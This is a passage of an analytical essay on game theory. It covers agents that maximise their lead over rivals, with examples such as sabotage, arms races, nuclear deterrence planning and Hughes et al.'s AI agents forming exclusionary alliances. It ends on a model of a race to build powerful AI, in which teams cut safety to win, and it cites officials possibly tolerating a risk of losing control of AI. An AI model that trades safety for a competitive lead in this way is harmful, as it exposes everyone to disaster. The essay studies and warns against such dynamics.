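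The theorem of Adler and colleagues implies that the one-sided game is strictly competitive in exactly three cases: the original game already was, Player I's own payoff never changes, or the two payoffs rise and fall together in a fixed ratio, with Player II's always changing by more. The third case roughly describes a partnership in which the rival gets the larger share of every gain.

### Three or more players

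With more than two players, the natural counterpart of the lead is an agent's own payoff minus the average of its rivals' payoffs, so an equal loss to every player still leaves all scores unchanged. Satoh and Tanaka (2018), in *On the relation between Sion's minimax theorem and existence of Nash equilibrium*, write this out for four firms that compete on relative profit and show that the scores add to zero. With three players, each payoff adds its full amount to its owner's score and takes half that amount off each rival's, so it contributes nothing to the total.

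With three players, however, two can gain together at the expense of the third. Suppose A, B and C each start with 10. A and B could trade with each other and gain 3 each, or they could each spend 1 on sabotage that makes C lose 10.

| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B, C) | Scores (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B trade | 13, 13, 10 | 1.5, 1.5, -3 |
| A and B sabotage C | 9, 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5, -9 |
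| A disaster costs everyone 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Every row is Pareto-efficient for the three players as a group, but A and B can both do better than in the first row by making a deal. They would prefer the destructive deal to the productive one.

*"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* notes that a three-player zero-sum game can contain any two-player game. For example, we could add a third player to the Prisoner's Dilemma who gains a point for every year either prisoner serves, so that the payoffs add to zero. If all three players are scored by their lead over their rivals' average, each prisoner's score is 1.5 times their own payoff. Both prisoners still do better if neither confesses than if both do, but each is still tempted to confess.

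Alliances require trust, and Hughes and colleagues tested whether AI agents could learn it. In one of their games, three players start with five chips each and take turns to give one away or throw one out. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie share the prize. Two players who swap chips can share the prize between them, but each could do better by accepting chips and giving none back. Agents that learned separately by trial and error threw their chips away, and all three tied. When the researchers let two agents sign binding contracts, those two learned to swap chips and shut out the third.

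Players in these larger games also lose the minimax theorem's guarantee. Hughes and colleagues note that the theorem has no general counterpart for more than two players. Satoh and Tanaka find that when all the firms differ in their costs or in the demand they face, their maximin strategies don't match their Nash equilibrium strategies. Cai, Candogan and colleagues show in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that a player's payoff can differ between Nash equilibria even in many-player zero-sum games built from two-player games, so the game may have no single value for that player.

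## Do such agents merely tolerate shared ruin, or bring it about?

An agent with the difference objective gains nothing by causing an equal loss to itself and its rival. But two such agents can cause one together, because each may have a reason to take a step that harms its rival slightly more than itself. If both take the step, their gains in lead cancel out and both end up worse off.

### A burst channel

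We can see this by changing one outcome in the game of the two farmers who share an irrigation channel. If both neglect the channel, it now bursts and floods their farms, so each gets -1000 instead of 0.

| Outcome | Payoffs (I, II) | Leads (I, II) |
|---|---|---|
| Both maintain | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Only Player I maintains | 1, 2 | -1, 1 |
| Only Player II maintains | 2, 1 | 1, -1 |
| Both neglect | -1000, -1000 | 0, 0 |

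Farmers who care about their own payoffs now have even more reason to maintain the channel. Maintaining is still dominant, since it gives a farmer 4 instead of 2 if the other farmer maintains the channel, and 1 instead of -1000 if the other farmer neglects it.

The leads haven't changed. Neglecting the channel gives a farmer a lead of 1 instead of 0 if the other farmer maintains it, and 0 instead of -1 if the other farmer neglects it. So neglecting is still dominant for farmers with the difference objective (lead-seekers, for short), and two of them will flood their farms. They would do the same even if each lost a billion points in the flood.

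Duersch and colleagues, who devised the original game, which has no flood, use it to show that competition over relative payoffs can lead to an extremely inefficient outcome even when the efficient outcome is the only Nash equilibrium. In one respect this is worse than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the prisoners hurt themselves even if they care only about their own sentences. The farmers would reach the best outcome available if they were simply self-interested.

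A lead-seeker is indifferent between (4, 4) and (-1000, -1000), but that indifference alone doesn't explain the flood, because neither farmer ever chooses between those two outcomes. Suppose Player II neglects the channel. If Player I neglects it too, Player I's payoff falls from 1 to -1000 and Player II's falls from 2 to -1000. Player I loses 1,001 points and Player II loses 1,002, so Player I's lead improves by one. Once the farms are under water, either farmer could end the flood alone by resuming maintenance, but neither will, because the neighbour would gain one point more. A tie-break in favour of higher absolute payoffs wouldn't help, since neither farmer faces a tie.

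The result is less extreme if only one farmer wants a lead:

| Who wants a lead | What they do | Payoffs without the flood | Payoffs with the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both maintain | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only Player I | Only Player II maintains | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Both | Both neglect | 0, 0 | -1000, -1000 |

When only Player I seeks a lead, it neglects the channel, giving up 2 of its own points to make Player II lose 3. There is no flood, because Player II keeps maintaining the channel for its own benefit. Player I would neglect the channel even if it knew that Player II was about to do the same, so it deserves no credit for the flood being avoided.

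### Games with two actions

A similar argument works for any symmetric game with two actions, X and Y. Suppose each player gets a if both choose X and d if both choose Y. If they choose differently, the player who chose X gets b and the player who chose Y gets c. The lead is zero whenever they choose the same action, so a and d make no difference to a lead-seeker. Y is dominant if c is greater than b, and X is dominant if b is greater than c.

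A lead-seeker therefore picks the action that comes out ahead when the players choose differently. But two lead-seekers will both pick that action, so they get a payoff that neither took into account.

Sometimes that payoff is good, as in Harmony, a game listed by Hargreaves Heap and Seven. Both players get 4 if both choose the first action and 1 if both choose the second. If they differ, the player who chose the first action gets 3 and the other gets 2. Two lead-seekers choose the first action and get 4 each, as self-interested players would.

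The payoff is bad in a game like chicken from Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*. Both players get 5 if both yield and 2 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 3 and the other gets 6. Two lead-seekers both refuse to yield and get 2 each, so they would both be better off if either one gave way. (A lone lead-seeker does well here, because a self-interested rival yields and leaves it with 6.)

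### When the objective gives no guidance

If b and c are equal, every lead is zero and a lead-seeker has no reason to prefer either action. Suppose two players each choose whether to help build something or help wreck it. They get 10 points each if both build, -10 each if both wreck, and 0 each if they choose differently, because their efforts cancel out. A self-interested player builds, because building earns 10 more points whatever the other player does. But all four combinations of choices are Nash equilibria of the difference game, so two lead-seekers could end up with any of them. If each decides by tossing a coin, both choose to wreck a quarter of the time.

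A tie-break would solve this problem, because every choice is a tie and both players would fall back on their own payoffs. But a tiny asymmetry can give them a reason to prefer one choice. Suppose a lone wrecker gets 0.01 from salvaged scrap, while the builder still gets 0. Wrecking is now dominant for a lead-seeker, the tie-break never applies, and both players end up with -10. If the builder got the extra 0.01 instead, both would build and get 10, so the 0.01 determines the outcome even though neither player ends up receiving it.

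### Minimum effort

Many games have more than two actions. In a minimum-effort game, the result depends on whoever contributes least. Suppose two firms each make half of a machine that is only as good as its worse half. Each chooses an effort from 0 to 10. Both firms gain one point for every unit of the lower effort, and each pays half a point for every unit of its own effort. If one firm's effort is x and the other's is y, the first firm's lead is

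(min(x, y) − x/2) − (min(x, y) − y/2) = (y − x)/2.

The quality of the machine no longer appears in the formula. A lead-seeking firm wants x to be as low as possible, so it makes no effort, regardless of what the other firm does. Two such firms get nothing, although each could have had 10 − 5 = 5.

Self-interested firms may also do badly in this game, because any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if both firms choose it. A self-interested firm that expects the other to make an effort of 3 has no reason to make more, but one that expects an effort of 10 will match it. A lead-seeking firm would respond to an effort of 10 by making none, which reduces its own payoff from 5 to 0 and the other firm's from 5 to -5.

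Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, describe a broad class of games that work this way. In these games, a player who chooses x against y gets

f(x) + g(y) + a(x, y),

where f is the effect of the player's own action, g is the effect of the other player's action, and a is a term that is the same for both players. The shared term drops out of the lead, which becomes

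[f(x) − g(x)] − [f(y) − g(y)].

A lead-seeker chooses the action x that makes f(x) − g(x) largest, where f(x) is the action's effect on its own payoff and g(x) is the effect on the other player's. It doesn't need to predict the other player's choice. The economists note that many textbook games fit this pattern, including some about public goods. If two people pay separately for something that benefits them equally, a lead-seeker pays nothing, however large the benefit is.

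### Selection on relative success

Agents can behave like lead-seekers even if nobody gives them the difference objective, because selection can favour actions that do well relative to others.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy can't do better and spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this idea for very large populations, where a stable strategy is always a Nash equilibrium strategy. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended it to small populations, where a stable strategy isn't always a Nash equilibrium strategy.

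Suppose the two farmers care only about their own payoffs but don't understand how the channel works, so each copies the other whenever the other did better last year. Both start by maintaining the channel and get 4. One year, one of them tries neglecting it and gets 2, while the neighbour gets 1. The farmer who neglected it is 2 points worse off than before but now does better than the neighbour, so the neighbour copies the neglect and the farms flood. If one farmer later goes back to maintenance, that farmer's payoff rises from -1000 to 1. But the neighbour's rises to 2, so the farmer who ended the flood copies the neighbour and neglects the channel again.

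To state this generally, let s be the action that everyone uses and let x be a newcomer's action. In a population of two, s is stable if

π(s, x) ≥ π(x, s) for every x,

which means that the player who keeps using s does at least as well as the newcomer. Subtracting the right-hand side from both sides gives Δ(s, x) ≥ 0. One player's lead is minus the other's, so the newcomer's lead, Δ(x, s), is at most zero. If both players use s, the lead is exactly zero. A player in the difference game therefore can't gain by switching from s to x, which makes s an equilibrium action of that game. Every step also works in reverse, so the stable actions are exactly the actions that both players could use, without randomising, in a Nash equilibrium of the difference game.

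Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, explains how the tests for Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability differ. The Nash test compares a player's payoff before and after it switches strategy, while the stability test compares the newcomer's payoff with everyone else's after the switch. A newcomer that makes itself worse off, but others even worse off, therefore fails the first test and passes the second.

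This matters beyond biology because, as Duersch and colleagues point out, groups whose members copy whoever did best often end up at stable actions in the long run. Two firms in a duopoly might copy each other this way, and engineers might create a similar process by keeping whichever AI program beats the others. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's idea to small groups of countries that can divide resources peacefully or fight over them. In their model, countries with evolutionarily stable preferences fight over some peaceful divisions that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium. The model shows that selection can favour conflict that self-interested countries would avoid, though it doesn't show that real wars start this way.

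The effect depends on the population being small and closed. Suppose four farmers share two channels, with two farmers on each. If one farmer neglects a channel, that farmer gets 2, the neighbour gets 1, and the two farmers on the other channel get 4 each. The three who maintain their channels average 3, so neglect doesn't spread if farmers copy the action with the higher average payoff. If three farmers neglect their channels, the lone maintainer gets 1 while the others average -666, so maintenance spreads. When there were only two farmers, the neglectful farmer's sole competitor was the neighbour they had harmed. *Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability in large- and finite-population "playing the field" models* finds more generally that the match between stability and Nash equilibrium in large populations holds approximately in finite ones if payoffs vary smoothly enough.

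### When lead-seeking and self-interest agree

The stable actions of a small population are sometimes Nash equilibrium actions, although Ania calls this "more the exception than the rule". It happens in constant-sum games, where the payoffs have the same total C in every outcome. A player with payoff a then has a lead of a − (C − a) = 2a − C, so the lead rises exactly when the payoff does. It also happens if players who change their action always affect their own payoff more than anyone else's, or if copying the most successful player always helps the copier.

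Guse and colleagues show that we need to check only the cases where everyone uses the same action and one player could gain by switching. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if every such switch either affects the player who makes it more than anyone else or gives the others no benefit.

The Prisoner's Dilemma passes this test. If both prisoners refuse to confess, either one can save two years by confessing, which adds eight years to the other's sentence. Prisoners who want a lead therefore make the same choice as prisoners who want less time in jail. The farmers' game fails the test because, when both farmers neglect the channel, one who starts maintaining it gains 1,001 points but the neighbour gains 1,002.

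We can expect extra harm from the difference objective when an action would help an agent but help its rival even more, because a lead-seeking agent will refuse to take it.

### Can zero-sum thinking pay?

Economists have often assumed that people who treat the world as zero-sum will hurt themselves when it isn't. Adam Smith made this argument against mercantilist trade policy, and Milton Friedman argued that firms survive only if they act as if they were maximising profit. Hargreaves Heap and Seven dispute that treating the world as zero-sum always has this effect. Their main results are about players who want high payoffs for themselves but always use a decision rule suited to zero-sum games, such as maximin.

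In one of their examples, two sides each have resources, say 100 units, and divide them between arms and production. They then split the combined output in proportion to their arms. In another, two players each pay for a safeguard on a system they share, and the system is safe if at least one safeguard works. Suppose safety is worth 100 to each player, and a safeguard that works with probability p costs 100p². The last column of this table shows the results of applying the difference objective to the same formulas.

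| | Both use maximin on their own payoffs | Nash equilibrium | Both maximise their lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units each side spends on arms | 41.4 | 50 | 100 |
| Payoff to each side | 58.6 | 50 | 0 |
| Chance that each safeguard works | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Payoff to each player | 50 | 44.4 | 0 |

Caution helps in both cases. A maximin player in the arms game prepares for a fully armed rival and finds that it does best to spend somewhat less on arms than in the Nash equilibrium. In the safety game, a maximin player prepares for a partner who does nothing, and therefore doesn't rely on the partner's safeguard. (Too much caution is wasteful, and if safety were worth 160 instead of 100, both players would do better in the Nash equilibrium.)

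Lead-seekers do as badly as possible in the arms game. A side that spends all 100 units on arms against a rival that spends g has a lead of (100 − g)²/(100 + g), which is positive unless the rival also spends 100. Each side therefore spends everything on arms, leaving no output to divide. In the safety game, both players benefit equally from safety, so a lead-seeker considers only the cost of the safeguards and adopts none.

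Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that maximin's successes aren't isolated cases. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, we can add amounts to each player's payoffs that depend only on the other player's action, like the charity's gifts to Player II in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma. These gifts don't change anyone's best responses. For any Nash equilibrium of the game, suitable gifts leave its payoffs unchanged and ensure that two maximin players do at least as well as they would in that equilibrium. Maximin can also give both players more than any Nash equilibrium does, and still do so after small changes in the payoffs, but only if both players have at least two actions and one has at least three.

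These theorems show what is possible. To measure how often it happens, the two economists examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions per player and no ties in the ranking of payoffs. A third of these games have exactly one Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Among those, maximin leads to the same outcome as the equilibrium in about 73% of games, a better outcome for both players in about 4%, and a worse outcome for both in about 23%.

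Another objective, minimax, tells a player to minimise the rival's best possible payoff. Two minimax players never both do better than in a Nash equilibrium. In the farmers' game, neglecting the channel limits the neighbour to a payoff of 1, whereas maintaining it would let the neighbour get 4. Two minimax farmers would therefore cause the flood, just as two farmers seeking a lead over each other would.

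### What about maximin on the lead?

Relative-maximin applies maximin to a player's lead. Hargreaves Heap and Seven mostly leave it aside because it changes players' preferences rather than their decision rule, and because other researchers have already studied how it relates to Nash equilibrium. But they report that it isn't always harmful, and that in the following game lead-seekers do better than players in the Nash equilibrium.

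| | Player II: x | Player II: y | Player II: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player I: x | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| Player I: y | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| Player I: z | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

For lead-seekers, this game is a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors in which x beats y by 5, y beats z by 3, and z beats x by 8. In equilibrium they choose x with probability 3/16, y with probability 1/2 and z with probability 5/16. Each gets 5.95 on average, compared with 5.75 in the only Nash equilibrium of the original game. Players who use maximin on their own payoffs get even more, 6.125.

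But the lead-seekers do well only by luck. In a quarter of plays they both choose y, which happens to pay 8 each. If it paid -1000 each instead, the leads would be the same, so lead-seekers would choose y just as often, and their average payoff would fall to about -246. Hargreaves Heap and Seven make a similar point about another of their games, where an action that beats every alternative would remain stable in Schaffer's sense even if the payoff to two players using it fell from 6 to 1. Players who use maximin on their own payoffs would respond to the change from 8 to -1000 by choosing z almost every time, and would get about 3 each.

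## Can the threat of mutual destruction deter such an agent?

A country that threatens to answer an attack with a devastating counterattack relies on the attacker to care about the devastation. Players who are cautious about their own payoffs change their behaviour when an outcome becomes disastrous, but lead-seekers don't if the disaster hits both sides equally.

### Two conditions

Suppose an agent and its rival get payoffs of p1 and p2 if there is peace, and w1 and w2 if the agent attacks and the rival retaliates. The prospect of war deters a self-interested agent if

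w1 < p1,

which means only that war leaves the agent worse off than peace. It deters a lead-seeking agent if

w1 − w2 < p1 − p2,

which we can rearrange as

p1 − w1 > p2 − w2.

The left-hand side is how much the agent would lose from war, and the right-hand side is how much its rival would lose. A lead-seeker therefore has a reason to keep the peace only if it would lose more from war than its rival would.

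For example, suppose an agent and its rival each score 100 in peace, while in war the agent scores -900 and the rival scores -950. A self-interested agent would lose 1,000 points by attacking, so it doesn't attack. A lead-seeker would also lose 1,000 points, but its rival would lose 1,050. Its lead would rise from 0 to 50, so it attacks.

Larger arsenals don't deter a lead-seeker if they add the same damage to both sides. If war led to (-1900, -1950) instead, a self-interested agent would have twice as much to lose, but a lead-seeker would still come out 50 points ahead. To deter a lead-seeker, the rival has to make war hurt the agent more than it hurts the rival. In the original example, the rival could do this by building shelters that cut its own loss from 1,050 to 950, which would leave the agent 50 points behind.

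To deter a self-interested agent, a threat of retaliation also has to be believable. Suppose the agent can seize a province, gaining 10 points while its rival loses 10. If the rival retaliates, each side loses 1,000 points instead. A self-interested agent attacks only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 1%. A lead-seeker attacks even if it is 99% sure of retaliation, because its lead grows by 20 if the rival gives in and stays the same if the rival retaliates.

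### When both sides want a lead

A war that raises one side's lead lowers the other's by the same amount. So if two lead-seekers face a war that would change the lead at all, one of them prefers it to peace. If the war would leave the lead unchanged, both are indifferent between war and peace.

War doesn't always follow, because a side may gain only from a war that its rival starts. Suppose whoever attacks ends up 50 points behind. Each side then waits and hopes the other will attack. But if the attacker ends up 50 points ahead, both want to strike first. A side that expects an attack has even more reason to hurry, since striking first would put it 50 points ahead instead of 50 behind.

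The threat of a loss that would leave both sides equal, such as a war that destroyed everything they had, would deter only the side that was ahead. Even that side might not be deterred if it expected its rival to overtake it for good.

### Refusing a good trade

The same test applies to agreements. Suppose a trade is worth 10 points to one side and 12 to the other. Two self-interested parties would both accept it, but a lead-seeker offered the 10 points would refuse, because its lead would fall by 2. It would also refuse a trade worth 1,000 points to itself and 1,002 to its rival, and it would accept a deal in which it lost 10 points and its rival lost 12.

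A side payment can't make the trade acceptable to two lead-seekers, since every outcome is already Pareto-efficient for them, but it can work if one side is self-interested. Suppose the trade gives the lead-seeker 10 points and its self-interested partner 12. If the partner hands over 2 of its points, the result is (12, 10). The lead-seeker is then 2 points further ahead than with no trade, and its partner is still 10 points better off.

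This kind of payment is easy to arrange in money. It is harder if the agreement is an arms treaty that would reduce the expected deaths in a war by 10 million on one side and 12 million on the other, because someone would have to find a concession that made up for the difference.

### Relative outcomes in nuclear planning

Some nuclear war planners did compare how the two sides would fare. Kaplan's *Wizards of Armageddon* describes a December 1960 briefing at the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command, where the analyst William Kaufmann presented a strategy of attacking military forces rather than cities. General Thomas Power, the head of the command, objected to the restraint and reportedly said that if the war ended with two Americans and one Russian, the Americans would have won.

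Power's remark fits the difference objective because it compares the two sides' numbers of survivors without regard to how few there are. But it was an angry outburst, reported secondhand, and isn't evidence of American policy.

Declassified documents are better evidence. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, from a later review of defence policy, gives four criteria that the Nixon administration adopted for its strategic nuclear forces in 1969. One was that the United States should always be able to retaliate. Another was that the Soviet Union shouldn't be able to do significantly more damage to American cities and industry than it would suffer itself.

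These two criteria roughly match the two conditions for deterrence. The ability to retaliate makes war worse than peace for the Soviet Union, which is enough to deter its leaders if they care about their own country's payoff. The limit on unequal damage would be needed if they cared instead about their lead. The review doesn't give this reason for the criterion, and a government might want such a limit for others, such as its standing with allies.

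Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, reports that the largest retaliatory option in the 1971 U.S. nuclear war plan would have used about 4,000 weapons against 6,400 installations. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger doubted that anyone would believe a threat to carry out such a plan over a crisis in Europe or Asia, and they asked for smaller options.

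The result was the US Department of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974). Its main objective was to deter attacks. If deterrence failed, American forces were to limit the war and try to end it by negotiation. If that failed too, the objective was to maximise US power "relative to the enemy" after the war.

The guidance included both ways to raise a lead. American forces would limit damage to the United States and its allies, and they would destroy the political, economic and military resources that the enemy needed to recover. The attacks were supposed to "prolong markedly" that recovery. The US Department of Defense's *Analysis of Targets Pursuant to U.S. Nuclear Policy (NSDM 242)* describes a study of which Soviet and Chinese targets mattered most for this purpose.

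This comes closer to the difference objective than anything in the earlier criteria, but planners who cared only about protecting the United States would still have had reasons to target recovery. The guidance says that greater relative power was meant to prevent the enemy from dominating the post-war world. The US State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, from the year before, argues that threatening Soviet and Chinese recovery would also help to deter a major attack.

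The guidance also put relative power last, to be pursued only after attempts to prevent and limit the war had failed, which a lead-seeker wouldn't do. It told planners to prepare options that spared the enemy's highest command centres, so that enemy leaders could control their forces and negotiate. That makes sense only if both sides could prefer a smaller war to a larger one. Two lead-seekers would never both prefer to stop, because one of them would gain from any further fighting that changed the lead.

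### Counting the enemy's survival as a cost

Analysts of nuclear stability have explicitly put a value on the enemy's losses. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. It measures this by comparing how bad it would be to strike first with how bad it would be to wait and perhaps be hit.

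Glenn Kent explains how he defined these costs in a memoir, RAND's *Thinking About America's Defense*. If D is the fraction of what a side values that a war destroys, the cost to side A is

C(A) = D(A) + λ(1 − D(B)).

The second term increases A's cost in proportion to what A fails to destroy on side B. Kent set λ at 0.3 because he assumed each side would care more about limiting its own damage than about damaging the other. If both sides lose 70%, for example, each side's cost is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79.

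We can rewrite the formula as

C(A) = λ + D(A) − λD(B).

The first λ is a constant, so it doesn't affect which outcomes A prefers. If we treat damage as a negative payoff, minimising this expression is the same as maximising A's payoff minus λ times its rival's. With λ = 1, this is the difference objective.

| Outcome | Damage to A, B | Cost to A if λ = 0.3 | Cost to A if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
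| Peace | 0%, 0% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| One-sided war | 20%, 90% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Equal war | 70%, 70% | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Near-total war | 90%, 95% | 0.915 | 0.95 |

Side A prefers peace to both the equal war and the near-total war when λ = 0.3, but when λ = 1 it rates the equal war the same as peace and prefers the near-total war to either.

Kent's formula gives peace a cost of λ, because A has failed to destroy anything, so a nuclear exchange can cost less than peace. The one-sided war in the table does, even with λ = 0.3. Kent writes that an exchange always costs more than peace, which would be true if peace cost nothing. This doesn't affect his stability index, because the index doesn't compare war with peace. It multiplies together each side's ratio of the cost of striking first to the cost of striking second, and it is 1 if neither side gains by going first.

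Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, does make that comparison. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses a similar formula, with L in place of λ and everything divided by 1 + L. Peace then costs L/(1 + L). If a side that strikes first would suffer damage of d and inflict damage of d′, striking is cheaper than peace when

d < Ld′.

A lead-seeker has L = 1, so it attacks if its own loss would be smaller than its rival's. A side with L = 0.6, which Canavan describes as moderately aggressive, attacks only if its loss would be less than 60% of its rival's.

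In Canavan's main example, both sides have L = 0.6 and the same forces, including 500 missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Peace costs each side about 0.38. If each vulnerable missile carries five warheads, striking first costs 0.33 and striking second costs 0.74. A side that was sure of striking first would prefer war to peace. But if each side is equally likely to get the first strike, the average cost is about 0.54, so both prefer to avoid a confrontation. A side would want a confrontation only if it were at least 88% sure of striking first.

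This protection disappears if both sides are lead-seekers. With equal forces, the side that strikes first gains exactly as much lead as the other side loses. A lead-seeker with an even chance of striking first therefore expects the same lead from a confrontation as from peace, and is indifferent between them. With a 51% chance, it prefers the confrontation.

An agent that seeks a lead over its rival is hard to threaten, but the value it places on the rival's losses helps deterrence by making its own threats to retaliate believable. In Canavan's model, a side that has been hit retaliates because it gets some value from damaging the attacker and has no other use for its missiles. If L, the weight on enemy losses, were zero, the side would gain nothing by retaliating, and an attacker might doubt that it would.

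These models show what follows from a chosen weight on the enemy's losses, but they aren't evidence of the weight any government used. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, also warns that damage to oneself and a failure to damage the other side fall on different parties, so adding them isn't formally a sound basis for decisions. The difference objective has the same problem, since it also compares two parties' payoffs.

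### Threats that nobody carries out

Self-interested parties sometimes have a good reason to think about their lead. In a bargaining model that John Nash published in 1953, each party commits itself to a threat, which it will carry out if the two fail to agree. Suppose they can make binding agreements and pay each other, and let M be the largest total payoff they could share. If the threats would give them t1 and t2, an agreement gains them M − t1 − t2 in total, which they split equally. The first party therefore gets

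t1 + (M − t1 − t2)/2 = (M + t1 − t2)/2,

and the second gets (M − t1 + t2)/2.

M is the same whatever they threaten, so the threats matter only through the difference t1 − t2. The first party wants to maximize this difference and the second wants to minimize it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that the best threats are therefore maximin strategies in the difference game.

Kalai and Kalai's contract for the two hot-dog vendors follows the same logic. They call the resulting payoffs the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, and if both went, they would earn $300 and $100. Nash's formulas combine that $200 difference with the vendors' best joint total of $680 to give the contract's $440 and $240.

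Each vendor earns $140 more under the contract than it would if both carried out their threats. But the first vendor's lead is $200 either way, so two lead-seeking vendors would have no reason to sign. This holds in general because the two agreed payoffs always differ by t1 − t2.

We can apply this to the war at the start of the section. Peace gives a total of 200. Suppose the best threat available is the first party's threat to start the war, which leads to (-900, -950). The first party is 50 ahead in that outcome, so the agreed payoffs are (125, 75), and it gets 25 points from its rival in return for peace. If it is self-interested, it does much better than the -900 it would get in the war.

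The model assumes that the parties can commit themselves to their threats. If they couldn't, the rival might refuse a self-interested party's demand for points, since that party would lose 1,000 points by starting the war. A lead-seeker doesn't need to commit itself. It ends up 50 points ahead whether it fights or takes the 25 points, so it has no reason to back down if the rival refuses. A self-interested rival couldn't deter the lead-seeker but could still avoid a war by giving it 26 points, which would put it 52 points ahead.

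## What does an order to "stay ahead" of an adversary ask an agent to do?

The lead-seekers described so far have an exact formula to maximise. Leaders usually give orders in ordinary language, and an order to "stay ahead" of an adversary doesn't specify how far ahead the agent should be or what it may give up to get there. The order could mean at least three things:

- Make the lead as large as possible. This is the difference objective, so an agent that reads the order this way is a lead-seeker.
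- Never fall behind, and otherwise do as well as possible. We can call an agent that follows this rule a never-behind agent.
- Do as well as possible, and pursue a lead only when it helps. A self-interested agent would read the order this way.

Suppose the agent can bring about any one of five outcomes. The last three columns show how each kind of agent ranks them.

| Outcome | Payoffs (agent, rival) | Lead | Lead-seeker | Never-behind agent | Self-interested agent |
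|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100, 90 | 10 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Sabotage | 80, 40 | 40 | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ruinous contest | -50, -120 | 70 | 1st | 3rd | 4th |
| Shared ruin | -1000, -1000 | 0 | 4th | 4th | 5th |
| Overtaken but prosperous | 150, 160 | -10 | 5th | 5th | 1st |

The lead-seeker chooses the ruinous contest, the never-behind agent chooses growth, and the self-interested agent chooses prosperity. The first two rank prosperity last, below shared ruin.

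### Making the lead as large as possible

An agent that seeks only a lead over its rival values sabotage as much as progress when both produce the same lead. Suppose an invention would leave the agent with 130 points and its rival with 90, while sabotage would leave them with 80 and 40. The lead is 40 either way, even though sabotage leaves the agent 50 points poorer. The agent will put its effort into whichever would add more to its lead.

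As in the earlier gamble, a lead-seeker doesn't count a risk against a plan if both sides bear it equally. Once its rival has overtaken it, at (150, 160), the lead-seeker prefers a loss that leaves both sides equal, because that closes the gap.

### Never falling behind

As long as it is ahead, a never-behind agent chooses as a self-interested agent would. It turns down sabotage and the ruinous contest because growth gives it a higher payoff. But if the only outcomes available are the contest and prosperity, it chooses the contest, giving up 200 points of its own to avoid being 10 points behind. The rule doesn't limit how many points the agent will give up this way. If a tie counted as a failure to stay ahead, the rule would exclude shared ruin at (-1000, -1000), but it would still allow (-999, -1000).

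A never-behind agent, however, stops once it draws level with its rival. Suppose an agent can repeatedly spend one point to destroy two of its rival's. If the agent has 100 points and its rival has 90, a lead-seeker keeps making this trade for as long as the offer lasts, while a never-behind agent does nothing. If the agent has 150 and its rival has 160, a never-behind agent spends 10 points, which leaves both with 140, and then stops.

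Two choices are enough to tell the three agents apart. Only the lead-seeker chooses sabotage over growth, and only the self-interested agent chooses prosperity over the contest. So we can't tell whether an agent will accept being overtaken by watching it when nobody is about to overtake it.

Two never-behind agents can also reach agreements that two lead-seekers can't. Only one agent can be ahead, but two never-behind agents can both accept a tie, and both would rather tie at (100, 100) than at (-100, -100). A treaty that guaranteed parity could therefore appeal to both.

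Unlike a lead-seeker's choice, a never-behind agent's choice can depend on where the rival's payoff scale starts. If we add 20 to all the rival's payoffs in the table, growth becomes (100, 110). Growth would now leave the never-behind agent behind, so it switches to sabotage at (80, 60).

Few plans are certain to keep an agent ahead. If "never" means making the chance of falling behind as small as possible, the agent prefers a contest that would certainly be ruinous but would keep it ahead to a plan with a 99% chance of growth and a 1% chance of being overtaken but prosperous. If it may accept up to a 5% chance of falling behind, it prefers the growth plan, but someone has to set that limit. People may reason in the stricter way too. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind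 a rival seemed unacceptable.

A self-interested agent may also work hard for a lead. Suppose being overtaken carried some chance of conquest, which would lower the agent's payoff from 150 to -200. The agent would then prefer growth, with a payoff of 100, if it thought the chance of conquest was above about 14%. But it would weigh that danger against the other things it wants, including its own survival.

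### Enmity in a race to build AI

An order to stay ahead can be especially dangerous when several parties receive one and the fastest way to get ahead is to take risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

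| Result | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| The team builds a working AI | 1 |
| Another team builds a working AI | 1 − e |
| Disaster | 0 |

The number e is the teams' "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. A self-interested team that would get nothing from a rival's success has an enmity of 1, even if it doesn't hate the rival.

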